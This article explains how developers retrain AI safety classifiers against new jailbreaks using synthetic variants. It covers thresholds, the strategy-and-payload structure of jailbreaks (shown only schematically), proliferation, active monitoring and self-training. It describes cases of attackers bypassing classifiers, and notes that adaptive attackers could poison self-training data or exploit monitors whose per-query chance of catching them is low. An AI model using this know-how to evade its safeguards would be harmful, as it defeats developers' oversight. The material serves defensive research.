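# Synthetic data augmentation for adapting AI safety classifiers to new attacks

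## Safety classifiers and why they need updating

A safety classifier, also called a guard, is a model that scores the text passing into or out of an AI system so that the system can block harmful requests and answers. Developers of large language models run one alongside the main model because training the main model to refuse has not been enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks also get past the classifier, and when a new one does, the developer may have only a few examples of it. In synthetic data augmentation, a language model writes many more examples like them, and the developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged set.

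### What a classifier reads and returns

In the simplest case text goes in and a number comes out, with higher numbers for text that looks more harmful. *SelfGrader* (2026), which describes a jailbreak detector, gives the usual rule for acting on that number. Write s(P) for the score of a prompt P and τ for the threshold. Then

d(P) = 1 if s(P) > τ, and d(P) = 0 otherwise,

where 1 means that the system blocks the prompt and 0 means that it forwards the prompt to the main model. Whatever the classifier has learned sits in s. The threshold τ is a setting, and the developer can change it in a moment without any training.

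Some classifiers return several labels at once. *GLiGuard* (2026) labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. In separate tasks, it detects which of 11 attack strategies a prompt uses and whether a response is a refusal. Detecting an attack strategy sets the prompt's label to unsafe, and detecting a refusal sets the response's label to safe.

An input classifier reads the prompt before the main model answers. It adds little delay and lets the answer appear on the user's screen as the model writes it, but it has to judge the request without seeing the response. An output classifier reads the response instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic. After every token (a word or a piece of one), it produces a new score estimating whether the complete response will be harmful, and generation stops once a score exceeds the threshold.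 During testing, one participant seemed to have defeated the whole system, but the classifier had flagged the response, and a fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through.

A response can look innocent to a classifier that does not see what the user asked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt. People paid to attack both systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one, a little under half the rate. A lower rate is what one would expect, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the newer system had only two vulnerabilities and the two systems guarded different Claude models. The exchange classifier used about 50% more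 compute. A later version screened traffic first with a classifier that needed less compute, and passed only about a tenth of it on to the exchange classifier.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful response from the defended system as a whole. It is usually lower than the false negative rate, because the main model may still refuse an attack that the classifier missed.

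The table below uses invented counts. A developer runs 200 attacks and 10,000 harmless prompts through an input classifier and tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Attacks missed (of 200) | Missed attacks that obtain a harmful response | Harmless prompts flagged (of 10,000) | False negative rate | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 300 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
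| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 50 | 10% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 36 | 10 | 30% | 18% | 0.1% |

Every row describes the same classifier with the same scores. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more innocent users, and raising it does the reverse. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports this tradeoff for a detector of harmful inputs. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector missed no harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless ones. At 0.5, it missed 3.3% and wrongly flagged 2.4%. At 0.7, it missed 19.7%.

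On that test set, which was balanced between harmful and harmless inputs, 0.5 looks like a sensible compromise. Real traffic contains far fewer attacks than harmless prompts, so a false positive rate that seems negligible in testing can make a product unusable. Suppose that a million prompts contain 100 attacks, and take the middle row of the invented table. The classifier stops 90 of the attacks and about 5,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than two in every hundred blocked prompts are attacks.

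For this reason, developers often decide first what share of harmless prompts they are willing to block. They then score a large collection of ordinary conversations and set the threshold so that only that share scores above it. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. *SelfGrader* instead defines the defender's goal as minimising the sum of the attack success rate and the false positive rate. This treats a one-percentage-point increase in either rate as equally bad, which few operators of a large service would accept.

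Holding the false positive rate constant also makes classifiers comparable, since a developer can make any classifier catch more attacks by lowering its threshold. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) held the rate at 1% and found that PromptGuard, an existing detector, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, while their own baseline missed 2.0%. A retrained classifier, too, may catch more attacks only because it blocks more harmless prompts. Retraining is worthwhile only if it improves the classifier's scores, so that fewer attacks get through for the same number of harmless prompts blocked.

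### Strategy and payload

Most jailbreaks that circulate among users have two parts. The attack strategy is the reusable part, such as a role-play or an encoding, and the payload is the harmful request that it carries. In schematic form:

[framing that asks the model to play a character without rules] + [HARMFUL REQUEST]

Piet and colleagues describe a jailbreak as an "exploit" joined to a payload, and the jailbreaks they collected from a public website often had an empty slot for the user's request. A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works for nearly any request in a domain. Sharma and colleagues consider these the main danger, arguing that a person without expertise would need reliable answers to many different questions to do something like produce a weapon.

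Reusing a strategy also helps the defender. If an attacker can use one strategy to deliver a hundred payloads, a single observed example reveals a good deal about the other ninety-nine attacks. But a classifier trained on that example alone may learn to treat the payload's topic, instead of the strategy, as the sign of an attack. If the defender combines the same strategy with many different payloads, the strategy becomes the most consistent feature of the training examples.

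The division is not always clean. An encoding changes the payload itself rather than adding text around it, and some attacks unfold over several turns, so there is no single string to split. Piet and colleagues studied only reusable, handwritten jailbreaks that work in a single message, where the division is clearest.

### Augmentation, and three ways to test it

Data augmentation means enlarging a training set with altered copies of its examples. Image researchers have long done this by flipping or cropping photographs. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so it keeps its label and doesn't need to be annotated again. In text classification, the equivalent is swapping words for synonyms or rephrasing sentences. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to jailbreaks and called it proliferation. They gave a language model one observed attack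 and asked it to write another in the same style for a different harmful request, repeating this until they had about a thousand attempts for each strategy.

The measured performance of a classifier trained this way depends heavily on the test data. Suppose a developer trains the classifier on variants of one role-play attack. The easiest test uses the same role-play with new payloads (new examples of a seen strategy). A harder test uses unseen variants of the role-play, perhaps with a different scenario or some words disguised. The hardest test uses a held-out strategy, such as an encoding when the training data contained no encodings.

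Peng and colleagues ran the first two of these tests on six strategies. They drew the payloads for training and for each test from separate sets of 100 harmful requests, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising a request from its training data. They call new examples of a seen strategy "in-distribution" and unseen variants "out-of-distribution". The second name can mislead, because every attack in that test modifies a strategy that the classifier had already trained on. A good result there does not show how the classifier would perform against a strategy unrelated to any in the training data.

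### Why the classifier changes faster than the model

Piet and colleagues observe that retraining a frontier model to refuse new jailbreaks is slow and expensive, so a deployed model's safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. A separate classifier can be much smaller than the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, built one of their exchange classifiers on Claude Haiku 3.5 and used it to guard the much larger Claude Opus 4. Updating a separate classifier also cannot make the main model worse at tasks such as coding or translation. At worst, the updated classifier blocks the wrong things, which a developer can measure before release.

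In its *ASL-3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the protections around its more dangerous models, Anthropic says that creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours. Deployment can add days. Anthropic expects that it can often make such adjustments within 1 to 10 days, but that responding to an attack that requires a new kind of defence would take weeks or months. These are Anthropic's own figures for its own system, and a developer with less automation should expect to take longer.

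Speed matters because attacks change. Piet and colleagues found that a detector they trained once and never updated missed more jailbreaks within months. They compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, which stops known attacks, is supposed to catch some new ones, and becomes less effective without updates.

### From red teaming to rapid response

Researchers have used one language model to attack another since at least 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does, and until then people had mostly written the attacks by hand. In the paper, one model wrote questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive answers, or 3.7%.

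They also fed some of the questions back to the first model as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive answers, so that it would write more like them. Peng and colleagues later did something similar with jailbreaks, but for a different purpose. Automated red teaming is meant to find varied failures that nobody has seen yet, while proliferation is meant to produce attacks similar to a known one.

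Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which first appeared in January 2024, proposed building a defence around quick updates. An automated system would read jailbreaking forums, test the latest reports and generate extra training data for the classifier, and a human would approve each update. The essay warned that attackers might try to poison the data. Its larger argument was that a defence that misses many harmful queries can still work if an attacker needs many queries to do serious harm. If a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each harmful query, the chance that it catches at least one in a hundred is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. But this assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. An attacker with a strategy that reliably gets past the monitor could send all hundred queries undetected, and the essay acknowledges that its scheme would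 then fail. Closing such gaps quickly is therefore much more important than the 5% figure alone would suggest.

By October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to show, before deploying a sufficiently dangerous model, that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking the whole class after seeing a handful of examples. This cut attack success sharply on the benchmark they published with the method. They argued against relying on a static defence, one meant to stop every attack from the day of release, mostly by pointing to past failures. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences for language models within hours of release, and a decade of research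 on the same problem in computer vision had produced little progress. In a 2025 report on its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic listed proliferation among its response techniques and said it aimed to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak.

Rapid response does not stop the first users of a new jailbreak. Peng and colleagues accept this when each failure does little damage and the developer has time to patch, but they say that rapid response may be inadequate on its own when a single answer could cause great harm. They also warn that attackers who know how rapid response works may design attacks to exploit it. The method also depends on somebody noticing the attack. In their benchmark, they assume that the developer can recognise a harmful response afterwards, using a slower and more careful check than is possible while the user is waiting.

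## Confirming a new attack and choosing a response

Before a developer can train a classifier on a new attack, somebody has to find the attack and show that it works. What they learn also determines the response. Some new jailbreaks resemble old ones so closely that ordinary traffic contains all the examples a classifier needs, and others exploit a software fault that more training data would not fix. Synthetic variants are most useful when an attack is unlike anything in the training data and the developer has seen it only a few times.

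### How new attacks come to light

A developer can look for new attacks by having a larger model or a human reader check responses that the system has already sent. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) calls this offline monitoring and includes it as a way to find jailbreaks that people are using and to measure how often new ones appear.

These checks need stored conversations, which customers may not want a developer to keep. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, from the same month, Anthropic conceded that the policy hurts its relationships with customers and justified it by the need to research and mitigate jailbreaks.

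The checks also need people to read prompts. To build a dataset, Piet and colleagues had Mistral, a small open model, answer prompts from WildChat and used OpenAI's moderation service to flag harmful answers. They read the 1,200 prompts behind the flagged answers and found 54 jailbreaks, or about one in 22. A production model is more likely than Mistral to refuse a harmful request that doesn't use a jailbreak, so a higher proportion of its harmful answers would probably come from jailbreaks.

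The developer learns of other attacks when somebody reports them. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its classifiers, paying more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and drew better answers. It estimated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the top rate. It also hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets.

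Government testers also report attacks to developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff met OpenAI's about once a week between May and August 2025. OpenAI says that by the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have triggered many moderation flags. Developers can therefore detect an attack from its failed attempts, before it succeeds. They also search for attacks themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming that looks for ways to hijack a web-browsing agent, so that OpenAI can patch them before anyone uses them.

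In a risk report from early 2026, Anthropic said that since May 2025 it had learned of jailbreaks through its bug bounty and outside red-teaming, and that it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public. Its attempts to search private forums had also found none, though it could not tell whether none existed or it had failed to get into the right forums. It had also reduced its emphasis on offline monitoring.

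Relying on reports works only if well-meaning people find the attacks first. Peng and colleagues add that these people need to use strategies similar to those of malicious attackers. If someone discovers a jailbreak and keeps it private, the developer can detect it only through its own logs.

### Establishing that an attack works

A strategy that gets one harmful answer may not work for other harmful requests. In Anthropic's public challenge to an early version of its classifiers, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Even participants who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the eighth. A developer who receives a report of an attack therefore has to try the strategy with other harmful requests before deciding how serious the attack is.

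Piet and colleagues automated this test in a procedure they call active monitoring:

1. The monitor checks each response with OpenAI's moderation service. If the response is harmless, the monitor ignores the prompt.
2. If the response is harmful, a language model separates the attack strategy from the payload and puts an empty slot where the payload stood. The researchers measured its accuracy at 95%.
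3. The monitor fills the slot with ten known harmful requests in turn, each from a different category of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral. The researchers chose requests that Mistral refuses when somebody asks them plainly.
4. The monitor counts how many categories of harm appear in the ten responses. If it finds at least five, it reports a jailbreak.

In symbols, write e for the extracted strategy, p₁ to p₁₀ for the ten payloads, and c(e, pᵢ) for the category of harm in the response to the two combined. The score is

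J(e) = the number of different categories among c(e, p₁), …, c(e, p₁₀),

leaving out harmless responses, and the monitor reports a jailbreak when J(e) ≥ 5.

Because the score counts categories rather than harmful responses, only a strategy that delivers the new payloads scores highly. Some prompts produce ten harmful responses without being reusable. For example, a long story that leads the model towards one particular request may get the same answer whatever the monitor puts in the slot. All ten responses then fall into one category, and the score is 1. If the strategy is too weak to overcome Mistral's training, Mistral refuses and the score stays near 0.

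On the researchers' test data, the monitor flagged 1% of harmless prompts and missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful response. One sentence in the paper's introduction wrongly gives 4.1% as the share caught. The monitor missed 18.5% when jailbreaks that had failed against the model were also counted, but it was never meant to find the failed ones. An effective jailbreak can also escape the first step if its user asks for something mild. The researchers expect a widely used jailbreak to reappear soon with a request that triggers the check.

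Some of the false alarms came from harmful requests that Mistral had answered without a jailbreak. Others came from harmless prompts with words such as "wound" or "abuse". Because a 1% false positive rate is high for real traffic, the researchers suggest using the monitor to flag possible attacks for human analysts rather than to retrain a classifier automatically.

The procedure can also miss working attacks on well-defended systems. Participants in Anthropic's challenge had to keep reworking their approach for each new question. If an attack needs that much adjustment, inserting ten stock payloads into it may produce ten refusals, and the monitor would dismiss a strategy that a patient person could use again.

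### Grading a confirmed attack

A jailbreak may work and still give an attacker very little. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing beyond routine defensive work. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is sensible because attackers gain little from breaking a safeguard to get what they could get from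 an unguarded model.

Anthropic built the same comparison into a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Graders score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many different tasks it works for. They also score how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack and how easily other people could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the grader assigns level 0 without scoring the other factors.

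One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have ranked far above 0 in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but it ranks at 0 today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. Graders may raise the calculated level, for instance when the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

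### Finding the right thing to fix

Many confirmed attacks do not call for new training data. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI systems, found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The center's team first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a hijacking attack on the model and took control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Because the fix was a software patch, its speed is little evidence of how quickly a developer can retrain a classifier.

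OpenAI responded to some of the UK institute's reports by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to the rest by training its classifiers further. Some of the reported faults let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Training on synthetic examples does not help when the classifier never reads the message.

When the classifier reads an attack but scores it too low, retraining is the natural response. Anthropic retrained its classifier for Fable 5 and says the new one blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in flagged harmless requests, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from better scoring and how much from blocking more requests overall.

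The 99% also applies to one specific technique. The security vendor Penligent reports a similar limit in its summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the particular attacks that the UK institute had found before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

A developer can also block a whole subject at first and narrow the block later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to let harmless uses through. This approach protects against attacks from the first day, but it also blocks legitimate uses until the developer finishes the narrower version.

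### When ordinary traffic supplies the examples

If new jailbreaks are mostly reworkings of old ones, the classifier can learn from the prompts that arrive every week, and a developer may not need to identify each new jailbreak or generate variants of it. To test this idea, Piet and colleagues needed dated jailbreaks, so they built JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset that runs from February to December 2023. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, the latter from WildChat.

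Around 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers collected 188 archived copies of the site and used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks people were using on each day. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw was equally likely to simulate a novice, who picks in proportion to a jailbreak's total votes, or an experienced user, who picks in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. The other 900 or so come from online forums, where the researchers checked thousands of posts and discarded most of them. They added a payload to each jailbreak that lacked one and used each payload only once.

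They first trained a classifier on one month of this data and left it unchanged. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

They then tried self-training. Each week the current classifier labelled every new prompt as harmful or harmless. The researchers added the prompts to the training set without correcting the labels, then trained a new classifier for the following week. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained classifiers missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the unchanged classifier missed 4.2%. Retraining with correct human labels for every prompt also gave a miss rate of 0.3%, so the human labels made no measurable difference.

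The classifier could improve by learning from its own labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A new role-play that borrows heavily from an old one might score 0.8 where the old one scored 0.95, which is still high enough for the classifier to label it correctly. Training on the new role-play teaches the classifier its new features, so it can recognise the next reworking, which the original classifier might have missed. Each new attack has to be similar enough to earlier ones for the current classifier to label it correctly.

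The researchers looked for conditions where this fails. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate.

| Initial human-labelled data | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly, all data | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly, all data | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly, all data | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
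| One week | Every two months, all data | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| One month | Weekly, most uncertain half | 2.0% | 2.2% | not tested |
| One month | Weekly, most uncertain tenth | 2.0% | 3.2% | not tested |

With only a week of initial data, self-training did not help at this false positive rate. The first classifier made too many mistakes, and the later ones learned them. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training cut the share missed from 4.5% to 2.7%, but retraining every two months left it at 4.5%. The self-trained classifier could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

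In the last two rows, the classifier was retrained only on the prompts it was least certain about, to save computation. This is common when people supply the labels, because a classifier learns more from an uncertain example than from an obvious one. Here the classifier supplied the labels itself, and its labels are least reliable on those prompts. Leaving out the easy examples removed most of the correct labels that would have outweighed the wrong ones.

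The researchers ran their main comparison ten times and everything else once. Across those ten runs, the unchanged classifier's result had an uncertainty of plus or minus two percentage points, so the difference between 2.0% and 2.5% means little. The much larger gap between self-training and human labels in the one-week rows is more reliable.

The way the data was produced gives stronger reasons for caution. The 3,000 JailbreakChat samples contain only 76 distinct jailbreaks, so the same text recurs many times with different payloads. The researchers also treated the day a jailbreak's votes peaked as the day it first appeared, which leaves out its early use by a few people. Both choices could make the changes look easier to follow than they would be in live traffic.

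They also assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not design jailbreaks to get past it. The people voting on JailbreakChat were trying to beat ChatGPT, not the researchers' classifier. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the current defence, would look for prompts that the classifier labels as harmless, and self-training would add those prompts to the training set with the wrong label. Anyone who can send prompts can also try to manipulate the training data. Jailbreaks drifted slowly in 2023, but those attackers were not trying to evade this classifier, and there is no reason to expect the same pace from attackers who are.

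### When an attack is unlike the old ones

Piet and colleagues also tested their detectors on two kinds of attack absent from the dataset, generated by GCG and AutoDAN, programs that search automatically for text that makes a model comply. The self-trained classifier caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. Active monitoring caught 59% and 40%, or 79% and 51% among prompts that drew a harmful response. It did better because it checks what a prompt makes the model do, so it can recognise an effective strategy even when the wording is entirely new. Most of its misses came from the second step, in which the language model had trouble separating strategy from payload when part of the prompt was gibberish.

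The researchers did not retrain on these attacks. They generated 1,600 AutoDAN prompts. If these had arrived in one week of traffic, the classifier would probably have labelled about 1,450 of them harmless, and the next round of self-training would have taught it to let them through. More traffic would likely have made the problem worse.

In this situation the developer has only confirmed examples, perhaps a handful from active monitoring or a single one from a bug bounty. Having a language model write variants is useful here because it turns a few reliable labels into a training set large enough to affect the classifier.

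A developer can get a rough idea of which case applies by scoring the confirmed examples with the current classifier. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If ten examples of a new jailbreak score between 0.4 and 0.7, the classifier already partly detects the attack, and training on correctly labelled traffic may soon raise the lower scores above the threshold. If all ten score below 0.05, they are very different from anything the classifier has learned to block, and waiting for traffic will not help. Most real cases will fall between these two, and a developer can use both traffic and synthetic data.

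The two kinds of detector also complement each other on more ordinary attacks. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained classifier missed in the main dataset, 57% drew a harmful response. Active monitoring caught three-quarters of these, or about 43% of all the misses. Another 14% drew a harmful response but escaped both detectors, and the remaining 43% drew no harmful response.

 

### What a delay costs

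While the developer finds and fixes an attack, people go on using it. Suppose that it succeeds r times an hour, that the developer takes D hours from the first success to detect it, and that a patch takes another P hours. The number of successes before the patch is

N = r × (D + P).

In a hypothetical case where an attack succeeds 5 times an hour and the developer takes 12 hours to detect it and another 24 to patch it, N is 5 × 36 = 180. Patching in 12 hours instead lowers N to 5 × 24 = 120. Saving an hour in detection lowers N by as much as saving an hour in patching, so faster retraining does little for a developer who takes a week to notice an attack.

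A jailbreak will succeed more times per hour as it spreads online. If the rate doubles every 12 hours, from 5 an hour to 10 and then 20, the attack succeeds 60 + 120 + 240 = 420 times in 36 hours. Patching after 24 hours instead of 36 would prevent 240 of those successes, compared with 60 if the rate had stayed at 5 an hour. If an incomplete patch stops nine in ten attempts at the original rate, the attack still succeeds 12 times a day, which adds 180 successes over 15 days.

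Anthropic's published figures give some idea of real values for P. In 2025 the company expected to make many classifier adjustments within ten days, and it predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By early 2026 it knew of none that had been public at any time since May 2025, which was better than predicted. But the jailbreaks it had found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It was still working on the most recent, and it did not say how long the others took. A developer may reasonably fix an attack less urgently when only a bug-bounty participant knows about it, so a public attack might be fixed faster.

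### Which harms patching suits

The formula's count starts at the first success, so if one success is enough to cause the harm, reducing D or P cannot prevent it. Patching suits harms that need many successful exchanges, because the patch can arrive before the attacker has finished.

Anthropic bases its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on this reasoning. It expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because new problems arise at each stage of the work. A jailbreak that lasts 36 hours lets such a person get answers to the questions they already know to ask, but not help when something goes wrong a month later.

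Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker might instead get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without the model. It thought this less likely in 2025 and still had no confident view in early 2026. A patient attacker could also save up questions for the next jailbreak. If a jailbreak were available one day in ten, a two-month project would include about six such days. Anthropic responds partly that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, which its limited testing supports.

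The total N also doesn't show how the answers were distributed among users. One person who gets 180 answers may have the sustained help that Anthropic is worried about, but 180 people who get one answer each do not. A developer therefore needs to count successes by account as well as in total. Peng and colleagues also ask whether people try a new jailbreak on trivial requests, such as making the model swear, before using it for anything dangerous. If they do, the developer gets some warning before much harm is done.

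When a single answer could cause harm, the protection has to be in place before the attack arrives. Anthropic describes one way it did this for Fable 5, which was to set the classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak that slightly shifts the boundary between blocked and allowed requests would then let through only those requests, not the dangerous ones. The drawback is that users have reasonable requests refused every day, even when no one is attacking.

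## Generating variants of an observed attack

Methods for generating variants differ mainly in how far the variants depart from the observed example. Close variants are nearly always still attacks of the same kind, but the classifier may learn little from them. An attacker's next attempts are better covered by more distant variants, though more of these are not attacks.

A single schematic example can go through each method in turn. Suppose the developer has found this prompt:

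[the model plays a museum guide] + [HARMFUL REQUEST A] + [the answer takes the form of an exhibit label]

The role and the answer format make up the attack strategy, and request A is the payload. The developer can generate up to 2,000 variants.

### Changing words

The smallest change replaces single words and leaves the structure alone:

[the model plays a gallery docent] + [HARMFUL REQUEST A, with a misspelling] + [the answer takes the form of an exhibit label]

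In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) used edits like these to build training data for a small guard model at Apple. They had a language model replace as many words as it could with synonyms or, in other variants, change the tense of the prompt. A short script can produce thousands of misspellings in seconds without a language model.

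These variants represent an attacker who keeps a working prompt and disguises the words that seem to trigger the classifier. Peng and colleagues simulated such an attacker in their tests. For one of their six strategies, the unseen variant contained some translated words, misspelled sensitive words and random inserted characters.

Word edits leave request A in every variant, so the classifier can still mistake the topic for the sign of an attack.

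### Rewriting the whole prompt

A paraphrase says the same thing in new sentences, a translation says it in another language, and a change of format moves it into a table, a letter or a piece of code. The strategy and the payload stay the same:

[in Spanish: the model plays a museum guide] + [HARMFUL REQUEST A] + [the answer takes the form of an audio-tour script]

Each variant takes only one call to a language model, so very large datasets are practical. Ilin's team generated a million queries, 200,000 of them paraphrases of existing ones. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, translates the original examples in a separate stage after generating them, so that attackers can't get past the guard by switching from English to another language.

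Rewriting an observed attack prepares the classifier for attackers who share a jailbreak and rephrase or translate it. This only works in languages that the generator writes well. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes an automated system for updating a guard at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Over about two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, and humans only had to confirm the threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The system failed on it twice because the models writing the variants were weak in that language, and Sangfor's security team had to take over.

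### Giving the strategy a new payload

Proliferation, the method that Peng's team introduced, keeps the strategy and replaces the request:

[the model plays a museum guide] + [HARMFUL REQUEST B] + [the answer takes the form of an exhibit label]

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer gives the generator one observed example and one target behaviour, which is a harmful request from a prepared list.
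2. The generator writes a short summary of the strategy in the example.
3. Using the summary and the example, it writes a new prompt that applies the same strategy to the target behaviour.
4. The developer repeats this with other behaviours, spreading the attempts evenly among them.

Peng and colleagues made their 1,000 attempts per strategy with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model. They gave the generator only one example at a time, even when the defender had several, because they assumed that a defender cannot tell which examples share a strategy. Showing the generator two unrelated attacks together might produce variants that mix the two. For attacks that unfold over several messages, they asked for a whole conversation and dropped the earliest messages of any example too long for the generator's context window.

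A simpler method would be to cut request A out of the prompt and paste in each request from the list. This takes almost no compute, but the text around the request would be identical in every variant, and the classifier could learn that exact text instead of the strategy. It also fails when the request isn't clearly separate from the rest of the prompt. If the museum attack mentions details of request A in the description of the exhibit, the prompt won't make sense with request B pasted in. A generator that has summarised the strategy can write a new exhibit that fits request B.

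Peng's team generated variants with models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, fine-tuned the classifier on each model's variants, and measured the attack success rate. The rate was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, though it didn't fall steadily with model size. The other defences they tried improved little with a better generator. A more capable model may understand a strategy better but refuse more often to write attacks, which could explain the uneven trend. Ming's team divided the work among GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, partly because a single model refused too many of the requests.

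Proliferation simulates people applying a known attack strategy to their own requests. It doesn't always succeed, and some of the variants Peng et al. published no longer contain the harmful request.

Ming's team had to use a different method when the payload itself was new. For example, a bank reported that the guard was letting through requests for help with gambling. These requests used no disguise, so there was no strategy to preserve. The generator imitated the examples and varied the topic within the category, for instance from poker to baccarat.

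### Combining transformations

A developer can also break the strategy into parts and reassemble them. For attacks with a new form, Ming and colleagues ask a language model to extract a set of rewriting rules, which they call operators, from at least 30 examples and a written description of the technique. One of the techniques they faced disguises requests in classical Chinese. Its operators covered archaic vocabulary, grammatical particles and sentence structure. The system then picks several operators and applies them one after another to a plain request s:

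x = oₖ(… o₂(o₁(s)) …)

The plain requests come from Sangfor's own collection, which covers ten categories of harm. The system checks that each batch uses the technique in all ten. It also applies the same operators to harmless requests, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything in classical Chinese.

Suppose the museum attack yields four operators: assigning a role, imposing a document format, using period language and splitting the request into numbered parts. Applying either one operator or two different ones in a chosen order gives 4 + (4 × 3) = 16 combinations, and applying each to 100 requests gives 1,600 variants. One of them might be

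[HARMFUL REQUEST C, in numbered parts] + [the answer takes the form of an exhibit label]

This variant has no museum guide. An attacker who realises that the classifier now detects the guide may well drop it and keep the label. Proliferation would rarely produce that prompt, because the generator is instructed to keep the whole strategy.

Ming's team tested each updated guard on Sangfor's own traffic using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses attacks or flags harmless prompts. F1 rose from 72.7 to 96.7 for classical Chinese, from 87.3 to 98.4 for a role-play technique, and from 68.7 to 97.0 for requests disguised in mathematical symbols. The first two gains include the effect of an extra training stage. Scores also rose, to between 92 and 98, on attacks of the same three kinds that were reproduced from published methods and that the system had not trained on, so the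 operators had captured more than the wording of the examples.

A round produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. People spend about two hours preparing the evidence. Generation then takes five hours, checking and selection three, and training six on eight H100 processors, for a total of 16 hours. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours for the same job.

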